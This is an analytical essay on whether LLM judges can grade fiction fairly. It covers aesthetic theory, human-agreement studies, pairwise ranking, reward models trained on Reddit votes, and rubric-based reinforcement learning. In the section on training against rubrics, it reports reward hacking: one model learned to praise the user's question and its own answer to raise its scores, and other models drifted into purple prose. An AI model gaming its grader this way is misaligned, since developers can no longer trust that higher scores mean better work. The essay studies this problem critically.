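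The argument has a weak point when we apply it to LLM judges. Sadler assumes that each piece of work has a true grade, and his markers tend to trust their overall impressions more than their itemized scores, but those impressions could also be wrong. The 53 readers in the 1961 study of freshman papers gave overall grades without a rubric and disagreed about nearly everything. Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with academics, so it doesn't show how often the two grades differ or which is better.

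### Two replies

The philosopher Monroe Beardsley thought general criteria were possible if they were general enough. According to Avci, he traced critics' specific reasons back to three merits: unity, complexity and intensity. For example, covering thirty years may weaken a play because such a long period tends to break up its unity. The same feature can help one work and harm another, as with exact perspective, which is a merit in a Rembrandt etching but would weaken a Cézanne still life. In a 1962 paper, Beardsley added that no single feature decides whether a work is good, because features help or harm in combination.

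This answers some of Isenberg's argument but little of Sibley's. A judge using a rubric takes two steps, first from the words on the page to "this is moving" and then from there to a grade. Beardsley's three merits help with the second step, but Sibley's argument is only about the first. "Unified" is on his list of terms that require taste, so a judge with a criterion for unity still has to decide whether a story is unified and can't do that from a list of features.

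Beardsley didn't accept "it moved me" as a good reason for a verdict, because it describes the critic's reaction without identifying what in the work caused it. The criterion "Emotionally Engaging" has the same weakness when it stands alone. He also thought that a critic who wasn't moved by a work could still recognize that it can move people.

Avci objects that this leaves out the feeling that makes a judgment aesthetic, and prefers Isenberg's view, in which the critic and the reader come to share a response. Avci may be right about human critics, but Beardsley's version suits an LLM judge better because the judge only has to predict readers' responses, as it does with pacing.

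The other reply comes from Sibley's own paper. He says people learn words like "graceful" from examples rather than rules. A model could learn the same way from stories that readers have found moving or mawkish, without written conditions. His argument is therefore against written lists of conditions, and leaves open whether a machine could judge well without one.

Sibley would probably say that such a model was still guessing, like the man with no taste. A good guess is enough for grading if it stays good when the stories change. The man's rules fail then, so a model trained on examples should have to pass the same test with Ada's last page.

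### What a rubric can still include

Rubric scores can be useful despite Sibley's argument. A sign that doesn't guarantee a quality can still accompany it most of the time, which may be enough to rank a thousand stories roughly. But the argument does mean that the signs alone can't justify a score. Someone has to check the score against readers' responses, and check it again if writers start producing the signs on purpose.

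Sibley also allowed that some features can rule a quality out. A painting entirely in pale pastels, for example, can't be garish. Similarly, a reunion in fiction can hardly be earned if nothing in the story shows what the two people meant to each other. A judge could apply a test like that and quote its evidence. A story that failed would probably have a real problem, though it could also pass and still be sentimental.

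This suggests a low anchor such as "The strongest emotion depends on a bond, loss or promise that the story mentions only when it needs it." The reunion on Reddit closely fits that description. A high anchor is harder to write. "The feeling is in proportion to what has happened" is accurate, but the judge still has to decide what counts as proportionate. Sample stories would probably help more than a longer description, especially pairs with the same ending and different beginnings.

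In their survey of narrative theory and language models, Liu and colleagues recommend building separate, theory-based measures of individual narrative attributes rather than one benchmark for narrative quality. Earned emotion would be a good candidate because general criteria easily miss it. But such a measure would still need judgments from readers who were asked specifically whether a story earned its emotion.

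### The Psychological Depth Scale

The closest large test asked a neighbouring question. Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models*, wanted to measure what a story does to its reader. They went through 95 articles and books, collected 143 possible criteria and merged them into five:

- *Authenticity*: whether the story feels true to human experience.
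- *Emotion provocation*: how strongly it makes the reader feel something, good or bad.
- *Empathy*: whether the reader can identify with the characters.
- *Engagement*: whether it holds the reader's attention.
- *Narrative complexity*: how rich the characters, relationships and conflicts are.

They then had five English and psychology students from the University of California, Los Angeles, rate 97 stories from 1 to 5 on each criterion. The students were the most promising of 47 applicants, and they attended a training session before rating the stories alone. The stories were about 450 words long. People on Reddit had written some of them, and GPT-4 and four smaller models had written the rest for the same prompts.

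The students' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) averaged 0.72, with 0.71 for emotion provocation and 0.74 for empathy. Agreement was much lower in HANNA, where the reliability of the empathy ratings implies a correlation of about 0.15 between two readers.

Judging by the published averages, the source of a story accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the students' emotion and empathy scores. Their high agreement must therefore come mostly from scoring individual stories alike, rather than from large differences between good and bad models. Careful selection and training probably helped. But five students from one campus may also have similar tastes, and another group of readers could agree just as closely on different scores.

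Four models then rated the same stories, using instructions like the students'. For the main results, Harel-Canada and colleagues had each model rate every story five times, each time with a different persona, such as a specialist in believable characters or in moments that evoke empathy, and averaged the ratings. The table shows the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between each model's averages and the students'.

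| Judge | Authenticity | Emotion | Empathy | Engagement | Complexity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

GPT-4o had the best average, 0.51, and Llama-3-70B had the best single result, 0.68 for empathy. The personas raised the correlations by about 20% on average, though part of that gain may come from averaging five ratings. Agreement among the personas was 0.90 to 0.94, far higher than among the students.

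These correlations are respectable but well below the highest a judge could reach. If five readers agree at 0.71, their averaged ratings have a reliability of about 0.92, and a perfect judge would correlate with them at about 0.96. No judge got above 0.57 on emotion or 0.48 on authenticity, the criterion closest to sincerity. Llama-3-70B was fairly good at predicting which stories evoked empathy but poor at predicting which ones felt true.

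All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a weak guide to what judges can do in late 2026. A newer judge would also have to be tested on a different question, because the one on the form was only how far the story provoked "emotion of any kind", on a scale from "Unmoving" to "Highly Emotional". The students' instructions also included whether the emotions made sense in the context of the story, which is close to asking whether the story had earned them, but this was only one of four questions meant to explain the criterion.

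GPT-4's stories did well on this scale. They averaged 3.53 for emotion, close to the 3.65 for the most popular Reddit stories, and 3.68 for empathy, compared with 2.95 for those same Reddit stories. This is weak evidence, though, because the published averages suggest that the students rated only about ten human stories, including four of the most popular ones.

Harel-Canada and colleagues warn that adding more emotional language can weaken a reader's response, and one of the sample stories, written by GPT-4, fits this warning. The story, about an alien who feeds on nightmares, mentions "intense guilt" and a psychologist's "deepest sorrow". The students gave it 4.2 for engagement but only 2.6 for both emotion and empathy. One student wrote, "I wasn't really emotional, but it was a good read."

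A popular human story about a depressed man and his even more depressed dog got 4.6 for both. At the start, the man needs an hour or two to get out of bed. By the end, he is up at five for a walk, and he realizes that the dog isn't the only one who has changed. The story states this outright, which might lose it points under "Tell-Don't-Show", but the earlier mornings have prepared the reader for it.

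The highest-rated story was also by GPT-4. Its narrator dies and wakes in a beautiful place that turns out to be hell, where the punishment is eternal regret. The story describes longing and remorse at length but never mentions anything the narrator did or failed to do. The students still gave it 4.6 for empathy and 4.0 for emotion. Perhaps they were thinking of their own regrets, in which case their feeling was real but the story had done little to earn it.

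## Do comparisons, reference texts or trained judges work better than a fixed rubric?

Instead of grading stories by a fixed rubric, researchers have asked judges to pick the better of two stories or compare a story with a published one, and have trained judges on choices readers have already made. A judge may not need a definition of earned emotion for these tasks, just as a reader can prefer one reunion scene to another without being able to define it. However, the judge's prompt often still includes written criteria.

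### Turning choices into ratings

A judge that picks winners leaves a list of wins and losses. The usual way to turn the list into ratings is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If story A has the rating *a* and story B has the rating *b*, the model assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

Suppose readers compare three drafts of a story. Draft A beats draft B in 30 of 40 comparisons, and B beats C in 24 of 40. The odds of A beating B are 3 to 1, so the gap between their ratings is ln 3, or 1.10. The odds of B beating C are 3 to 2, so the gap is ln 1.5, or 0.41. If we set C's rating at 0, B's is 0.41 and A's is 1.50. Nobody has compared A with C, but we can predict from their ratings that A would win 82% of the time.

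That prediction could be wrong. Perhaps A beats B on plot, while C is funny enough that readers overlook its flaws. If A and C then split their 40 comparisons evenly, no set of ratings could match all three results, and the model's ratings would only approximate them. Bradley-Terry assumes that all the stories lie on a single scale of quality, just as an average of 22 criteria does.

The model can also allow for a judge that favours one position in the pair, by adding a term, *h*, to the rating of whichever story comes first. If two stories are equally good and *h* is 0.5, the first one wins 62% of the time. Researchers can estimate *h* by running pairs in both orders. The correction makes the ratings fair on average, but it can't recover a real preference from a judge that changes its answer whenever the order changes.

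### A benchmark that stopped giving grades

Lech Mazur runs a public benchmark in which models write short stories around ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object and a motivation. As of August 2025, according to *Lech Mazur Writing*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, each model wrote 500 stories, and seven LLM judges graded every story from 0 to 10 on 16 questions. In April 2026 Mazur archived the grades and began ranking models by pairwise comparison.

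He says he switched from grades to paired comparisons because both stories in a pair answer the same brief, so a model can't win by getting an easier prompt. That is a sensible precaution, but he could have achieved the same thing by keeping the grades and giving every model the same briefs. His explanation includes no check against human readers, so the switch isn't evidence that comparison brings a judge's verdicts closer to theirs.

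The first ranking covered 23 models and more than 9,000 judgments. The judgments directly compared only 134 of the 253 possible pairs of models, and the other comparisons are inferred from the ratings, as they were for drafts A and C. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came first at its highest reasoning setting and second at a medium one, but the margins of error overlap.

Mazur's main ratings come from a method closely related to Bradley-Terry that also counts how strongly the judge preferred the winner. He lists Bradley-Terry ratings for reference. Ernie 5 and Grok 4.1 Fast rank 17th and 18th on the main scale, but both have a Bradley-Terry rating of −14.98, while no other model is below −5. Both probably had few comparisons and lost them all. If a model never wins, a lower rating always fits the results slightly better, so the software keeps lowering the rating until it stops running.

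Epoch AI stopped updating its copy of the results after the switch, because a model's rating can now change without its stories changing. For example, if we shift the three drafts' ratings so that they average zero, as Mazur's do, draft A gets 0.87. If we then add a draft D, two points below C, A's rating rises to 1.53. A fixed rubric doesn't have this problem as long as the judge stays the same.

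### Comparative judgement in schools

Schools have used the same method for longer. No More Marking, a company that sells it to them, calls it comparative judgement. Teachers choose the better of two pieces of pupils' writing, and software combines their choices into a scale. LLMs now make most of the choices in the version the company recommends, which had covered nearly half a million pieces of writing by February 2026, according to No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026).

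No More Marking argues that people are better at relative judgments than absolute ones. Its article *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* describes a game with eight shades of purple, in which most players get less than half right when they judge each shade alone and all of them right when they compare. One reader commented that this was a poor analogy for marking. An experienced reader already has standards for judging an essay, while the players have had no training in scoring shades of purple.

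LLMs seemed to benefit from comparison too. When No More Marking gave them a rubric and one piece at a time, it found the results "underwhelming", with some large errors it couldn't explain. EQ-Bench's *Judgemark* calls head-to-head comparison a "relatively easier task" than scoring many criteria.

*The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou, 2026) reports that two people agree about which piece of creative writing is better around 85% of the time, and that the AI judges agree with people 82% to 83% of the time. Most of the big disagreements came from human mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. Christodoulou and co-author Chris Wheadon sell the method through the company Wheadon heads, and their article ends by offering readers free credits to try it.

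The two percentages may not be directly comparable. No More Marking told a reader that it checks each human choice against the final scale, which combines many judgments, most of them by AI. Such a scale should agree with a person more often than a single judge would. If two people agree 85% of the time because each makes independent mistakes on about 8% of pairs, a perfect scale would agree with either of them 92% of the time. If they agree 85% of the time because everyone agrees on 70% of pairs and opinion is evenly split on the rest, a perfect scale would agree with either of them only 85% of the time. The AI judges are therefore between two and ten points below the maximum.

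This is still a good result, but the writers were schoolchildren, whose work varies much more than stories by two leading models do. No More Marking also includes criteria in the judge's prompt, so this wasn't a test of comparison alone. Comparing stories in pairs also doesn't change a judge's preferences. EQ-Bench's judge was comparing pairs using nine criteria when it chose the overwritten Rita Mae Brown imitation that experts disliked.

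### Is it the comparing or the counting?

Comparative judgement may work simply because several people see each piece of writing, while in ordinary marking often only one does. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher studied English exam essays that had been both compared in pairs and marked several times. They tested which scores best predicted the students' results on other assessments. Extra marking improved the predictions, and so did statistical adjustment of the marks. They concluded that the number of judgements could explain any advantage of comparison.

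If that also holds for LLM judges, a fair test would have the rubric judge grade each story as many times as the other judge compares it, preferably using several different models. Mazur's benchmark already had seven judges when it used grades, so it is less clear that comparison would improve its results.

Absolute grading may be especially weak at the extremes. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes a 2026 test of three leading AI systems on more than 750 psychology essays. The systems matched the human degree class about half the time and often misjudged the best and worst work. A judge that compares two texts and has to choose a winner can't give both a safe middle grade. But the study didn't test comparison, and its result isn't comparable with No More Marking's 82%, because matching a degree class is harder than picking the better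 of two essays.

Comparison is attractive for judging qualities that are hard to put into a rubric. The *Editorial* in issue 33 of *Research Matters*, an assessment journal, says that quick overall choices let judges use expertise they can't easily specify, and adds that first impressions of people are also quick and intuitive. A judge could choose the right story for its earned ending or for its pretty opening sentence, and the recorded win would be the same.

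A writer also learns little from losing a comparison. If draft C loses to draft A 82% of the time, the writer still doesn't know whether the middle drags or the ending is false. The judge can add comments, but they may not explain its choice. Mazur suggests that absolute grades may still be useful for diagnosis, so it seems reasonable to rank drafts by comparison and use a rubric to find out what to fix.

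### Measuring a story against a published one

A judge can also compare every story with the same good example. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, using the stories from Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, where the AI models wrote from plot summaries of the *New Yorker* stories.

The judge compared each AI story with the published one on all 14 Torrance tests, scoring it from +2 (significantly better) to −2 (significantly worse). It scored each test twice, with the order of the stories reversed the second time, and the AI story passed if the two scores added up to at least −2. An AI story could therefore be rated slightly worse than the *New Yorker* story both times and still pass. The three AI stories for each plot were then ranked by how many tests they passed.

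With Claude 3.5 as the judge, this ranking matched the experts' on 75% of pairs, compared with 64% for the original yes-or-no questions. There were only 36 pairs, so the improvement is from 23 correct to 27. Li and colleagues tried four pass marks on these same stories and kept the one that worked best, so the 75% is probably a little high. The rank correlation with the experts was 0.49 at that mark and between 0.20 and 0.37 at the other three.

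The published story may not have been the main cause of the improvement. The new prompt also told the judge to analyse the stories before answering, and Li and colleagues tested the two changes separately.

| Version of the prompt | Claude 3.5's correlation with experts | Qwen2-72B's correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| Published story only | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Analysis first only | 0.45 | 0.16 |
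| Both changes | 0.49 | 0.22 |

When the judge already analysed the text before scoring it, adding the published story raised the correlation by only 0.04 for Claude and 0.06 for Qwen. On a second set of 50 texts, where the reference was a story by GPT-4, the method raised Qwen's pairwise accuracy from 72% to 78% but left GPT-4o's at 78%.

Li and colleagues also warn that a reference, like any sample text, could lead the judge to favour its style or cultural norms and mark down unconventional work. If the reference ends with Ada silently handing Joe his coat, a version in which she throws it at him and they both start laughing might score lower on subtext, even if it moved more readers. Several very different references would reduce this risk, but each would add to the cost, and someone would still have to choose them.

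### Learning from Reddit votes

A trained judge learns from thousands of preferences rather than from a fixed example. For LitBench, Fein and colleagues paired stories that people had written for the same Reddit prompt and treated the one with more upvotes as the winner. They kept a pair only if the winner had been posted later, because earlier stories have more time to collect votes. They also required a clear difference in votes and balanced the pairs so that the longer story won no more often than the shorter one. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

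The filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting times levelled off at about 65% accuracy. Another, trained on about a million pairs without the length balancing, reached 70%, mostly by choosing the longer story.

The best judge learned with the Bradley-Terry formula. It reads one story at a time and gives it a number, and training reduces

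loss = −ln P(the winner beats the loser)

If the judge rates the winning story 1.10 higher than the losing one, the loss is 0.29. If it rates the winner 1.10 lower, the loss is 1.39, and training changes the judge more. The trained judge can score a single story, although it learned only from pairs. But its scale has no anchors describing what each score means, so a high score means only that the story resembles those that won.

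This judge, built on a small Llama model, agreed with the votes on 78% of the test pairs, compared with 73% for the best unmodified judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With 2,480 pairs, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Fein and colleagues also gave the unmodified judges some advantage by trying several prompts for each family of models and keeping the most accurate. Some of those prompts asked which story would get more upvotes, which isn't quite the same as asking which is better.

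A judge can learn things from votes that rubric writers struggle to express. Fein and colleagues looked for features that predicted the winner and found that warm scenes between family members counted in a story's favour, while long explanations of an invented world and sudden shifts from despair to hope counted against it. Such a shift resembles what EQ-Bench calls an unearned transformation, but here nobody had to write the criterion.

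The judge did much worse on new AI stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge chose the best and worst for each. Forty-six people recruited online then compared the two, with no votes to guide them. They preferred the judge's top choice 56.4% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of only 0.26. The judge's first and last choices out of 64 should have been easy to tell apart. Perhaps the AI stories were much alike, or perhaps the judge had learned preferences that don't carry over to AI writing.

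The judge was even less accurate at predicting expert preferences. It was right on 47.2% of pairs from Chakrabarty and colleagues' original study, slightly worse than guessing. It scored 47.8% on a set of edited drafts and 66.8% on passages that imitate well-known authors. A judge trained on Reddit votes predicts those votes well, but it needs testing before it is used for anything else.

### WritingPreferenceBench and its 81.8%

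In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can recognize good writing when neither text has obvious mistakes. Their dataset, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of AI-written texts. The researchers removed texts with serious errors and say they matched the pairs for length. Fourteen unmodified judges averaged 53.9% across the two languages, while the best reward model scored 81.8% in English.

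However, the lengths don't look well matched. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at about 960 and 790, so some very long preferred texts account for much of the gap between the averages. A judge that simply favored longer texts might have had an advantage.

Judges' scores also varied widely around the 53.9%. In English, Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% and OpenAI's o3 only 48.1%. The description of the test doesn't mention running each pair in both orders, so a preference for the first or second text could have pulled some judges' scores towards 50%.

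Ying and colleagues attribute the 81.8% to reasoning. Three of their seven reward models write out an argument before choosing, while the other four only produce a number. The table shows how often each model picked the preferred English text, first for all kinds of writing, including résumés and advertisements, and then for fiction.

| Reward model | Reasons first? | All English pairs | English fiction |
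|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 89.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 58.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 62.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 49.0% |
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 33.9% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 33.9% |

The three reasoning models average 67.0%, so one model's 81.8% isn't typical of the approach. On fiction, the other two did worse than RM-Mistral-7B, which doesn't reason. The best and worst of the three are about the same size but score 25 points apart, and reasoning can't explain the gap because both models reason.

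Some of the figures also look wrong. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have the same English results for seven of the eight kinds of writing, and the same averages and standard deviations. The only difference is 48.0% against 49.0% for functional documents such as résumés. Two unrelated models are very unlikely to match this closely by chance, so one row is probably a copying error. Leaving one out raises the average for the non-reasoning models only from 52.3% to 54.2%. But Ying and colleagues cite the larger model's results as evidence that size doesn't help, and half of that evidence is now doubtful.

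The other reward models' percentages for English scripts are all consistent with a set of 23 pairs, but the winner's 85.9% doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 23. This may be harmless, for example if the model ran several times, but a result so far above the rest needs repeating.

### Does it help to reason before choosing?

Fein and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained a judge to name the winner directly, and it did almost as well as their best model. When they trained it to write an explanation first, accuracy fell to 72%, though larger versions reached 74%. They suggest that explanations add noise to judgments of taste.

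The explanations came from GPT-4.1, which agreed with the Reddit votes on only 70% of pairs when it judged alone. The trained judge may therefore have learned to reason like a weaker judge. Liu and colleagues' small models had also learned from other models' reasoning, and some got stuck repeating themselves. Both results are evidence against copying another model's reasoning, but they don't show whether a judge could learn better reasoning of its own.

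Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps unmodified judges. In Li and colleagues' test, analysing first raised Claude 3.5's correlation with experts from 0.14 to 0.45. Testing the same model with and without this step is a cleaner comparison than testing different models, but the test covered only 36 pairs. Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between an unmodified model's reasoning ability and its accuracy, but their reasoning models also differed from the rest in other ways, which could have hidden a real benefit.

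The content of a judge's reasoning may matter more than whether it reasons at all. Fein and colleagues found that judges were right 14.8 percentage points more often when their explanations discussed the plot, while most other features of the explanations made little difference. Stories with a plot worth discussing may have been easier to judge. But if discussing the plot does make judges more accurate, that would be a reason to ask them for the kind of evidence the earlier anchors require, such as the question a scene leaves open, instead of a general opinion.

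A better test would train the same model twice on the same pairs, once to choose directly and once to write its own reasoning first, with a reward only for correct choices. Until someone does this with fiction, asking an unmodified judge to analyse before choosing is a reasonable precaution, but there is no good evidence that a trained judge needs to do so.

### What votes and trained annotators measure

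Even the same models scored differently on the two benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.0% on LitBench and 49.3% on WritingPreferenceBench's English pairs. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 70.0% and 56.6%. The benchmarks used different prompts and also defined "better" differently.

Reddit votes come from people who chose to read the stories for pleasure, so they are a fairly natural sign of enjoyment. They also reflect jokes, the author's reputation and whatever is popular in that community. A reader who votes for one story may never have seen the other, so a pair ranked by votes shows which story was more popular, not which one a reader chose after comparing them.

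WritingPreferenceBench used 11 annotators with experience of judging creative work, four of them for the English texts. They trained for eight hours, practised on 50 examples and then scored texts one at a time from 0 to 3. A 3 meant original work fit for publication, and a 2 meant competent but predictable work. Ying and colleagues then paired texts whose scores differed by at least one point, provided at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better.

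Nobody compared the pairs directly here either. The "preferences" are rubric scores given by people, so a judge that does well on them has learned to apply that rubric. This is useful if the rubric is good, but some of its guidance is narrow. The rubric describes effective pacing in a narrative as "a clear beginning, development, climax, and conclusion", which could count against the version of Ada's story that starts with Joe's return.

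A third dataset, from *STORYALIGN* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026), has 1,133 sets of four stories, and a judge must pick the best story in each set. Four language models usually chose the right answer by vote and people checked it, but people ranked the stories themselves when the models strongly disagreed. GPT-4o was the best existing judge, with 66.3% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. A small Qwen model that the researchers trained on about 100,000 pairs reached 75.0%. The same training brought a Llama model to only 61.4%, so a trained judge isn't always better than a large unmodified one.

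Xia and colleagues also found that existing judges did worse on test sets where the right answer was a human-written story, and that their own judge did better on those sets. But about 30,000 of its training pairs ranked a human story above an AI rewrite of it, often one with a deliberate flaw. The judge may have learned to recognize human prose, which would raise its score on this test without making it better at judging fiction. The researchers based their assumption that the human version deserved to win on a check of 20 samples.

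Their results include another trained judge, WQRM, which Chakrabarty and two colleagues had built largely from experts' edits and ratings of AI writing. It picked the best story in 24.0% of the sets, no better than guessing. LitBench's judge, trained on ordinary readers' votes, had been close to chance on most of the experts' preferences. A trained judge can therefore beat a fixed rubric when the new stories and readers are like those in its training data, but each of these judges lost most or all of its advantage when the stories and readers changed.

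## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy the rubric?

Trained judges can lose accuracy when the stories change. Training a writing model on a judge's scores deliberately changes the stories, because the model learns to write whatever scores well. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described an early version of this training for tasks without a single right answer, and other researchers have since used it on fiction.

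### From scores to updates

In each round of training, a judge scores several of the model's stories for the same prompt. A program combines each story's scores into one number, the reward, and training then pushes the model towards the stories with above-average rewards and away from the others. In the most common methods, the size of the push depends on the story's *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

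Suppose a rubric has four criteria, each out of 20, and a model writes four drafts of Ada's story. Draft 2 adds rain on the window and lamplight on Joe's coat. Draft 3 has a better plot, in which the neighbour who tells Ada to stop waiting turns out to know where Joe is.

| Draft | Imagery | Elegant prose | Atmosphere | Plot | Reward out of 100 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain version | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50.0 | −0.56 |
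| 2. More imagery | 14 | 13 | 13 | 10 | 62.5 | +1.30 |
| 3. Better plot | 10 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 57.5 | +0.56 |
| 4. Weaker prose | 9 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 45.0 | −1.30 |

Draft 3 scores six points higher on plot than the plain version, the largest improvement on any criterion. But draft 2 gets more than twice the push, because the added imagery raises three scores and the better plot raises only one. Even a perfect 20 for plot would only bring draft 3 level with draft 2. This happens even if the judge scored every draft correctly. If the program first averaged the three imagery-related scores, then averaged the result with the plot score, draft 3 would lead by 65.0 to 58.3.

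Each draft gets a single reward for all its words, so training on draft 2 makes its ordinary plot more likely along with the rain. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about how far apart the rewards were. Rewards of 60, 61 and 62 give the same three advantages as 40, 60 and 80, so a model can learn as much from a judge's random one-point errors as from real differences in quality.

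### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart pointed out that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

In ordinary stories, good imagery may well predict quality. A writer who describes Joe's coat on the hook has probably also thought about why Ada left it there. But a model trained on the scores can learn to add the coat without connecting it to anything. If every story eventually got 19 for imagery, whatever its plot was like, we could no longer use the criterion to tell which stories were good, even if it had predicted quality before.

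Graders often reward ornament, so we would expect models to learn it. Rajendhran and colleagues found that models trained towards the merits in their rubric wrote "systematically purple prose", so the researchers added a penalty for overwrought language.

The damage may not show at first. *RubricArmor* (2026), which proposes repairing rubrics before training starts, cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues of models trained on a reward model's scores. In that study, training past a certain point lowered the scores from a second reward model used as the standard. A developer who saw both scores rise early on could be wrong to assume that both would keep rising.

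### Closing the loopholes

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics and trained a model named Rubicon on about 5,000 samples. Besides adding up weighted scores, their program can apply a *veto*, which cancels the reward for everything else when a critical criterion fails, and *saturation*, which makes further gains on a criterion count for less once its score passes a threshold. Saturation alone would make little difference to Ada's story, because none of draft 2's scores is especially high.

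Early in training, the model learned to exploit particular criteria. Huang and colleagues examined responses with suspiciously high rewards and found the model praising the user's question and praising its own answer. They wrote a defence rubric that gives a response zero if it does either. They report that this prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer.

Those two rules would catch little in fiction, since overwritten stories rarely contain praise for the prompt. The procedure is more useful. A developer could periodically read the highest-scoring stories and look for traits they have begun to share.

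Rajendhran and colleagues' rubric for POLARIS awards up to 100 points for six merits and deducts up to 151 for ten faults. To deduct points for a fault, the judge must quote up to 12 words from the story. Narrative arc, pacing and the ending share one merit worth 20 points, and its top band requires that each section contribute to the story and that the ending feel earned. Because the score is shared, a higher one doesn't show whether the pacing or the ending improved.

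The deductions favoured short stories, so Rajendhran and colleagues reduced the reward for stories below the requested length. A story half as long as requested kept about 71% of its reward. Each group of six stories included one written by a human. This story usually scored higher than the model's own attempts, especially early in training, and so pushed the model towards writing that it wouldn't yet have produced itself.

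*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) used a different rubric for every prompt. A Qwen model proposes 15 to 20 dimensions, then selects and merges them until five to eight remain. Each dimension has a description of its scope and five to eight score bands that explain how the levels differ. Merging is meant to prevent the problem in Ada's drafts, where nearly the same quality was counted three times, as imagery, elegant prose and atmosphere.

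Zhao and colleagues then give the rubric to the writing model as well as the grader. After training, a second small model, RubricGen-4B, supplies rubrics for new prompts. Including the rubric could help the writing model identify what a prompt requires, but it could also encourage writing that satisfies each line of the rubric and has no other strengths.

### Did human readers see an improvement?

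All three groups report higher scores on benchmarks, but their evidence from people differs.

| System | Benchmark | Before | After | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubicon (Huang and colleagues) | EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 | 77.8 | 81.9 | No figures reported |
| Writer-R1-8B (Zhao and colleagues) | WritingBench, literature and art | 0.70 | 0.88 | Four experts, all kinds of writing: 0.59 to 0.74 |
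| POLARIS-9B (Rajendhran and colleagues) | EQ-Bench Creative Writing | 59.2 | 70.3 | Two readers: 67.5% win rate over the untrained model |

The two EQ-Bench rows aren't comparable because Rajendhran and colleagues' judge was GPT-5.4, which didn't exist when Huang and colleagues ran their test.

Rubicon's average over seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5, but more than a third of that gain came from Judgemark, which tests grading rather than writing. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a later paper by another group, found that Rubicon also beat its untrained version on several open-ended benchmarks but did worse at following instructions. Huang and colleagues say they collected human ratings at scale, which standard benchmarks didn't consistently reflect. Without those ratings, we can't tell whether people liked the writing more or less than the benchmarks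 suggest.

One of the paper's own examples gives some reason for doubt. A rubric for a "plain narrative" style calls for short, simple sentences, restrained emotion and nothing overly polished. Asked when it had felt most alive, the trained model described a solo trek in the Alps, with a valley that was a "mosaic of emerald forests" and the line "My body was a symphony of ache". The untrained model had replied that it had no such experiences. The trained model's answer sounds more like a person, but its ornate language hardly fits the rubric.

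The human ratings of Writer-R1 are better evidence. Four experts rated anonymous responses, and both sizes of the model scored clearly higher than their untrained versions. But the experts had to use the same criteria as the model judges, and Zhao and colleagues don't report the fiction ratings separately.

Writer-R1 may also have had an advantage on the benchmark. RubricGen-4B writes its criteria from the prompt alone, as WritingBench does, so if the two sets are similar, the writer starts with some of the criteria it will be scored on. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which had no extra training, scored 0.864 after revising its answers with RubricGen-4B's rubrics, compared with 0.796 in the ordinary test. For the smaller Writer-R1, reinforcement learning accounts for only 0.047 of the total 0.182 gain. The rest came from the earlier stage, in which the model learned to imitate selected examples with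 the rubric provided.

POLARIS had the most independent check. Two freelance readers rated 60 texts, three for each of 20 prompts, without knowing which model had written them. POLARIS beat its untrained version 23 times and lost nine times, with eight ties. Against Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size, it won 14 times, lost 13 times and tied 13 times. The readers agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.36 for the overall score. Some of the prompts weren't for fiction, including one for the background to research on a supermarket's computer system.

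Gemini 3 Flash, the judge that supplied the training rewards, favored POLARIS more strongly than the readers did. Its pairwise comparisons on another set of prompts gave POLARIS a rating of 1419, Qwen3.5-27B 1285 and the untrained model 1086. If these ratings use the usual chess scale, POLARIS should beat Qwen3.5-27B about 68% of the time and the untrained model about 87% of the time. The readers' figures were 51% and 67.5% with ties counted as half a win, and 52% and 72% with ties left out.

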